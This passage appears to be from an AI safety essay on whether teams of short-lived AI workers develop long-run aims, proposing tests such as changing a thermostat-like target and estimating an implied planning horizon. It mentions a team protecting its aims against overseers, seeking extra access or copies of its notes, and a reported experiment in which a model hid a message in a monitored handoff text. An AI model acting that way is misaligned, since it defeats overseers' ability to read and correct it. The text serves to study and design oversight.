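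The team is meant to hold a slow variable at a target that people have chosen. A thermostat with a heater does the same when it keeps a room at 25 degrees for years, so this kind of long-run control isn't worrying in itself. A team would be worrying if it pursued aims nobody gave it, or protected its aims against the people in charge.

One test is to change the written target. The building's owner could lower it from 25 degrees to 22. If the room settles at 22, the aim was in the written target, where people can change it. If later workers keep finding reasons to go back to 25, the aim is also somewhere else. Testers could then replace the workers with a different model, or erase their informal notes and keep only the official record, and see which change stops the return to 25.

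Another test is to look at how the team trades the present against the future. Suppose it regularly spends an hour today to save three minutes a day from tomorrow on. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per day, the saving is worth

$$
0.05\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{0.05\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}
$$

hours, which is at least 1 only if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.95. The team therefore acts as though it looks some three weeks ahead, even if each worker's reward stops at the end of the day. That is harmless if the overseers' approvals account for it, since then the foresight is theirs. If the team makes such investments when no instruction or approval asks for them, and especially if they go into extra access or copies of its own notes, it has a horizon that nobody meant to give it.

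Some current AI teams explicitly include a persistent agent, such as Cursor's root planner. Whether this defeats the proposal's purpose depends on how the planner was trained. A planner trained on the final success of whole projects has the incentives that the proposal was meant to remove. Those incentives are much weaker if training rewarded the planner for plans that were approved on their merits before anyone carried them out.

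The loan experiment weakens one defense of divided work, that a team is easier to inspect than a single agent because its long-term memory consists of documents people can read and edit. The record in that experiment was a short text passed from one step to the next, and it carried a hidden message even though a monitor read all of it. The model learned to write such messages because its training rewarded the first step for what happened in the second. An employer who wants readable notes should therefore judge the notes on their own and never reward a worker for how well later workers do with them.
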